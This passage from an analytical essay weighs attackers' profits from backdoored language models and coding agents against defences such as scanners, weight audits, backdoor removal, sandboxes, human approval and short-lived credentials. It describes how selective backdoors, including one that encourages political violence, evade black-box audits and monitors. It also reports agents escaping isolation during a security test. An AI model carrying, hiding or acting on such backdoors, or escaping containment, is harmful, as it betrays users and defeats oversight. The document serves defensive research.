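Making the model more positive hardly worked, with a best score of 0.10. Das and colleagues suggest that the model was already favourable, and found that it was less likely to produce the positive training answers than the negative ones. The scale may also understate the effect because it measures only negativity, so a neutral answer and a gushing one could both score close to zero.

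This evidence suggests that a company would find it easier to make a model insult a rival than to make it praise the company's own products, but the rival's other competitors would benefit too.

Das and colleagues didn't test whether the answers changed anybody's mind, and an attacker may have to change a lot of minds to gain anything. Suppose the attacker's candidate is behind by 10,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so just over 5,000 would have to switch. That is about 0.5% of the voters if a million of them ask a major company's model about the candidates. A model with 2,000 users couldn't change the result even if it convinced all of them. Partial success is also less useful here than in theft, because a thief can sell whatever passwords they get, while an attacker who wins over too few voters still loses the election.

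A backdoor triggered by a political topic activates for anyone who asks about it, including testers. Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias the least worrying kind of tampering because testers can find it by asking a model many political questions. A provider willing to take that risk could get the same answers by adding an instruction on its own servers and removing it after an election.

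Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a backdoor that would reach far fewer people. They trained three models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help a certain politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. In about 70% of the test conversations where the models were supposed to do this, at least one reply did. When the user's views weren't extreme, the rate was at most 2.5%. An attacker with this aim doesn't need thousands of successes, because one assassination could change a country's politics.

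Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about never triggered the behaviour. But making the backdoor this selective took far more training. An ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations for the selective one, including many that taught the model when not to respond. An employee would have to hide all that training data from colleagues, and an AI reviewer could pick out poisoned examples when reading it.

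### Why a state might still use something else

States can also steal passwords and bribe people. Banerjee and Aarne base their ranking partly on past attacks such as Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. Triton is good evidence that states want to sabotage things, but because it was ordinary malware, it is weak evidence that they would do so through a model's weights.

Their coding agent scenario has a similar problem. Chinese spies first steal the logins of engineers at an AI company, then use what they learn to get poisoned data past its filters. With those logins, they might be able to steal the model itself or tamper with the company's software, and would see results much sooner. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that a state could have its agents inside a target organisation plant a trigger phrase in the files, but those agents could often just copy the files.

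They add that states were unlikely to put much effort into making a rival's models less capable, because AI wasn't yet central to developing weapons. They expect that to change.

A state that puts a backdoor in its own country's models endangers that country's whole AI industry. Foreign customers who learned of a backdoor in one Chinese model would probably distrust all the others. Even the DeepSeek-R1 result, which CrowdStrike thought was probably unintended, led VentureBeat to write that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese rules. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $20 billion a year abroad and would lose a quarter of it for one year after a discovery. A 5% chance of discovery then costs the country $250 million on average. That cost may not deter a spy agency that doesn't have to pay for the damage.

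That risk doesn't apply to a backdoor in another country's model. Companies in the spies' country might benefit from its discovery, as Chinese companies do at the end of Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. The state would still risk retaliation if investigators traced the attack back to it, and it would first have to get the backdoor into a foreign developer's model.

A backdoor makes the most sense for a state when the target is hard to reach in any other way. For example, a foreign ministry might run an open-weight model on a network with no connection to the internet. Outsiders can't send that model a prompt injection or use a stolen password to log in. A backdoor would have no way to send documents out of the network, but it could still make the model give bad advice. The trigger would have to come up in the ministry's own work, and the attacker might never find out whether it did.

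## How detection and containment change the attacker's return

A defence can make a backdoor unprofitable without stopping every attack, because the attacks that still succeed have to cover the cost of the whole operation. In the profit formula, scanning models before use reduces N, the number of copies in use. Restricting an agent's permissions reduces u, the share of copies that can act. Sandboxes and human approval reduce s, the chance that the payload succeeds, and credentials that expire quickly reduce v, the value of a success. Defenders have less influence over t, the chance that the trigger arrives, because they don't know what the trigger is.

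### Scanning a model before anyone uses it

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. Its user doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload, or have a clean copy of the model for comparison. The scanner relies on the fact that the backdoored models had memorised their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones.

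The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and generates 510 continuations with different settings. The continuations often contain pieces of the poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner picks out recurring strings and adds each one to ordinary prompts. If the string is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and very different from its usual answer. The scanner then generates longer answers with the ten most suspicious strings to check whether any changes the model's behaviour.

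The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose payload was a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six whose payload was insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

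The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many of the backdoors also responded to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An attacker can train a model to ignore partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that this might defeat their method.

Microsoft says the scanner can't check a model that customers reach only through a provider's service, and that it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. None of the tests involved an agent that runs commands. The scanner might catch a backdoor that always issues one fixed command, since this resembles the fixed-output tests. A payload that varies with the harness would probably require a new check for the final step.

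A trigger based on a topic may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model to see whether any would reveal the backdoor. Only one was related to it, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. They tested only the idea that a model leaks its poisoned data, not Microsoft's full scanner. The result is still discouraging, because topics are among the triggers that victims can set off without the attacker's help.

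### Looking for a known behaviour

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied an easier problem, in which the defender knows what bad behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some models complied with harmful requests, some labelled harmful requests as safe, and others became very negative.

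Three methods that use a model's internal calculations to search for text that produces the backdoor's behaviour found ordinary jailbreaks but never the trigger. Trying candidate strings one at a time did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added the trigger to their list of about 24,000 random tokens and put each candidate where the trigger had been during training. A defender who tries the trigger will therefore probably recognise it, but may never try it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases.

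In a LessWrong post about the same project, Hughes and colleagues report a method that recovered the trigger 42% of the time by measuring how strongly each token interferes with the weights responsible for refusing requests. They argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because every model has many harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when asked to.

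That seems to contradict Microsoft's claim that its scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. But the scanner's last step compares answers for similarity or counts flaws in code, so someone has already decided what would look suspicious. The disagreement is partly about how specific that decision has to be.

Hughes and colleagues also criticise the backdoors that researchers use for testing, including their own, as unrealistic. Cheap fine-tuning changed their models noticeably. Scores on a truthfulness test changed by between −7.5 and +10 points, and many tokens besides the trigger also jailbroke the models. A defence that fails on these models will probably fail on better-made ones too, but success on them is much weaker evidence that the defence would work on better-made ones.

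This criticism is most relevant to a patient attacker inside a leading AI company. A criminal who spends $50 on computing and uploads the result would use the same sort of cheap fine-tuning as the simple test backdoors, and a hobbyist who wants a free model may not test its truthfulness. The test backdoors may therefore be fairly realistic for the attackers who care most about cost.

Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the payload and tried to work out triggers defined by their meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

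### False alarms on a large hub

Defenders can also inspect the weights directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested this against Lazarus, a technique that adds a backdoor by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspected models one at a time from a set of 114 edited and 103 clean ones, with up to two hours for each. The paper also describes an automatic detector built from five measurements of the weights.

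| Auditor | Edited models it caught | Clean models it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Automatic detector | 91.4% | 9.7% |

Astra returned no verdict on nearly all the clean models, so it could flag a model as suspicious but almost never clear one. The researchers fitted the detector to this one attack and tested it on edited versions of the same three models it was trained on. It might do much worse on a backdoor made another way.

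Suppose a hub has 100,000 models, of which 100 (an invented number) contain a backdoor of this kind. At these rates, the detector would catch about 91 of them and flag about 9,700 clean models. Astra would catch about 73 and flag about 970 clean models. Like Herley's criminals, the hub is looking for something so rare that a fairly good test produces mostly false positives.

Provenance checks could shorten the list. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends that hubs compare each model with its stated original, since ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly while a Lazarus edit changes a few by a lot. The comparison helps less with a backdoor added by fine-tuning. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that their refusals have been removed. All of them differ from their originals, so a difference alone doesn't prove that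 a model has a backdoor.

A user can avoid most of this uncertainty by downloading the original developer's release, which costs nothing unless they wanted the changes.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In November 2026 Antipov reported on three methods for removing backdoors, including one that Li and Kim (2026) describe in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. They make several copies of the suspect model, usually six, and give each a different backdoor. They then compare each copy with a copy trained only on clean data. The parts of the network that change in similar ways every time are probably where backdoors tend to form, so Li and Kim reset those parts and repair the model with about 200 clean examples.

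The table shows attack success rates for two sizes of Llama 2, averaged over five ways of planting the backdoor.

| Model and payload | Before | After fine-tuning on clean data | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, changes the tone of answers | 28.2% | 29.2% | 2.1% |
| 13B, changes the tone of answers | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| 7B, refuses requests | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| 13B, refuses requests | 87.7% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

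The method worked far better than fine-tuning alone, but left a usable backdoor in the last row. In one test the repaired 7B model scored 5.7 for conversation, better than the backdoored model's 3.5 but below a clean model's 6.3. The method also requires training a dozen copies of a model, which few individual users would do, though a hub could do it once for everyone.

Faster methods edit the weights without retraining. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, used one on adapters, which are small sets of weights added to customise a model. The edit cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero in less than five seconds. But with most of the editing methods they tested, brief retraining on five samples brought the rate back above 90%. A criminal who has published a model can't retrain a stranger's copy, so this weakness matters more to a company that keeps buying data from a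 dishonest supplier.

A developer who controls training can act earlier. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) put their own triggers in the training data and then trained the model to ignore them, which also weakened the attacker's trigger. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of backdoors that cause rude answers fell from 49–88% to at most 0.5%. However, the model followed only 77–81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a clean model. That is a large loss for a developer with no particular reason to suspect poisoning.

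Backdoor removal would be most useful if people could apply it to every model as a precaution. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that its method did little harm to models that process images and text and had no backdoor. If the same were true of coding agents, users could apply removal to each download without first deciding whether it was suspicious.

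### Limiting what a triggered agent can do

Containment restricts what an agent can do, so it works whatever the trigger is. A short command can download and run a program of any length, but *Lazare, veni foras* points out that the damage is still "bounded by the agent's permissions". By default, the popular agent programs OpenClaw and Hermes Agent give a model access to the command line, the network and the user's credentials. Almost every copy of a backdoored model running in them with those settings can therefore carry out such a command.

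Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. The developer in the opening example wanted a list of to-do notes, so her agent needed read access to one project and nothing else. A sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules, can enforce such limits even if the model attempts something outside them.

A sandbox that allows no outside connections would prevent two of the three harms in *Kerkoporta*, because the agent couldn't report the developer's commands or let the attacker in. It wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the project, since an agent that edits code needs permission to change files. A backup outside the sandbox would make that loss much smaller.

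Many agents need some internet access, so a company might allow connections only to approved sites. An attacker can still use an approved site to get data out. The malware in the Nx attack put stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories, and most software companies would allow connections to GitHub.

Sandboxes can also fail. *Lazare, veni foras* cites OpenAI's report that in July 2026 its agents got past isolation controls during a security test and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Those agents were highly capable and were working on hacking tasks with some safeguards off. A small model that issues one fixed command is much less likely to escape.

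Suppose a developer spends ten minutes a week maintaining the list of approved sites. At $60 an hour, that costs $520 a year. In the profitable version of the earlier example, the payload succeeds on 100 of 2,000 copies, so each user has a 5% chance of becoming a victim. If the sandbox stopped every attack, it would be worth having for anyone who would lose more than $10,400 in one. In the version where the attacker loses money, the chance is 0.1%, so the loss would have to exceed $520,000. For many people, backdoors alone wouldn't justify that expense, but the sandbox also limits the damage from prompt injection and malicious software updates, which are far more common.

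Human approval is harder to sustain. If an agent asks permission 100 times a day, reading each request for 30 seconds takes 50 minutes. Most people would soon start approving requests at a glance, which is called approval fatigue. Suppose careful reading catches 80% of harmful commands and a glance catches 10%. The payload's success rate would fall from 50% to 10% with careful reading, but only to 45% with a glance. A sandbox can make approval more useful by letting the agent do routine work without asking, so that it requests permission only before acting outside the sandbox. If that cuts requests to five a day, reading them carefully takes two and a half minutes.

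Containment does not stop a backdoor whose payload is a wrong answer. An insurer's model can approve a false claim from inside a perfect sandbox, so the insurer would need people to check a sample of the model's decisions.

### Passwords that expire before anyone can sell them

Stolen credentials are worth less if they stop working soon. Suppose a credential lasts for a time L, the theft happens at a random moment during that time, and the thief needs a time H to use or sell it. The chance that it still works is

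1 − H / L, or zero if H is longer than L

If a thief takes two days to find a buyer, the chance that a stolen credential still works when it is sold is about 98% for one that lasts 90 days and 71% for one that lasts a week. A credential that lasts only a day will always have expired by then.

Short credential lifetimes are much less effective against automated theft. A program that uses a credential within a minute has a 98% chance of success even if the credential lasts only an hour. An attacker who keeps control of the machine can also steal each new credential as it arrives. Short lifetimes therefore hurt thieves who sell stolen credentials more than those who use them immediately, as TeamPCP's malware did.

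### How one discovery affects every copy

Most victims may never notice an attack, but a single one who does can warn everybody else. Suppose a backdoor would succeed on 100 machines, one after another, and each success has a chance r of leading to a report that makes all users stop using the model. The expected number of successes, including the one that leads to discovery, is

(1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰) / r

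If each success is worth $200 and the backdoor cost $5,000, the attacker's return falls quickly as r rises.

| Chance that a success leads to discovery | Expected successes | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | $15,000 |
| 1% | 63 | $7,700 |
| 4% | 25 | About zero |
| 5% | 20 | A loss of $1,000 |

The attacker loses money even though 19 out of 20 victims notice nothing. Logs of commands, file changes and network connections can raise r because somebody can use them to investigate later, even if the agent's own summary left out the harmful command.

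A monitoring program might also catch the payload as it happens, which Matsuoka treats as a separate problem from finding the trigger. He cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to rank a case of imminent bad behaviour above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Those were controlled experiments, and an attacker could train a backdoor to avoid a known classifier. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models using the same kind of signal, but their method worked no better than random changes.

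The calculation assumes that everyone hears the warning. If half of the remaining users don't, the attacker with a 5% chance of discovery per success gets about 60 successes instead of 20, and makes $7,000. Hubs can take down a model but can't delete the copies people already have. Someone may also have compressed the model or merged it with another and published the result under a new name. A hub that can trace these versions and contact their users could reduce the attacker's income as much as better detection would.

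Early discovery is a bigger threat to a backdoor than to ordinary malware, which can steal everything as soon as it is installed. The malicious versions of LiteLLM did their damage in less than an hour. A backdoor that waits for an uncommon trigger might have gained the attacker nothing in that time. A backdoor triggered by a date is an exception, because every copy can activate before the first warning.

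Discovery can also lead to prosecution, since the hub knows which account published the model. But the account may not reveal who was behind it, as the investigators of the Trivy attack found. Civil liability would mainly deter companies with assets to lose, such as a data supplier, while a criminal in another country may never pay damages. Making hubs liable for dangerous models would give them a reason to pay for scanning, although they might respond by deleting thousands of harmless models.

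### A scanner and a sandbox in the worked example

In the profitable version of the example, the attacker takes in $20,000 and spends $5,000. We assume that $500 goes to making the model and $4,500 to finding users.

Suppose the hub scans every model before anyone can download it and catches 88% of backdoored ones, as Microsoft's scanner did in its easier test. After each rejection, the attacker makes a new version for $500, which has the same chance of getting through as the last. On average, the hub rejects 7.2 versions before one gets through, which costs the attacker an extra $3,600.

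Now suppose the hub doesn't scan, but 60% of the users whose agents can act run them in a sandbox that blocks 90% of payloads. The attacker's takings fall by 54%.

| Defence | Attacker's takings | Attacker's costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Scanning | $20,000 | $8,600 | $11,400 |
| Sandboxes | $9,200 | $5,000 | $4,200 |
| Both | $9,200 | $8,600 | $600 |

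The sandbox reduces the attacker's return more than scanning does here because a failed scan costs the attacker so little. Scanning alone would remove the profit only if it caught about 97% of attempts. With the sandboxes in use, catching 89% would be enough. If the attacker could run the scanner privately and produce each new version for $50, scanning alone would have to catch 99.7%.

Rescanning models later would cost the attacker more. If the hub runs a new scanner on old models after the attacker has paid to promote one but before the trigger has reached anyone, the attacker loses the full $5,000 on each model caught. At an 88% detection rate, the attacker would expect to take in only about $2,400, and so would lose money on average.

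Scanning also matters more when the attacker can't keep trying. A dishonest employee may get only one chance to put a backdoor in a company's next model, and an 88% chance of detection would then remove 88% of the expected gain. Scanning is the better defence for users who won't set up a sandbox, and against wrong answers, which sandboxes can't block. Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't remove the profit in this example unless at least 75% of users whose agents can act had one.

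### Who should act first

*Lazare, veni foras* puts auditing the weights first in its advice to hubs and vendors, and recommends making it routine. Microsoft is more cautious, recommending its own scanner only as one part of a larger set of defences. If Hughes and colleagues are right that a defender must know a backdoor's purpose to find it, general scanning will always miss some backdoors, and limiting permissions becomes more urgent.

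Which defense to adopt first also depends on who is choosing. A model hub can protect thousands of people with one scan but can't control what they let their agents do. A company can restrict its agents without waiting for a better scanner, and the restrictions would be useful even if none of its models had a backdoor. A developer that trains models for other people has the strongest reason to invest in detection and removal, because its customers may use the same weights where no sandbox would help.
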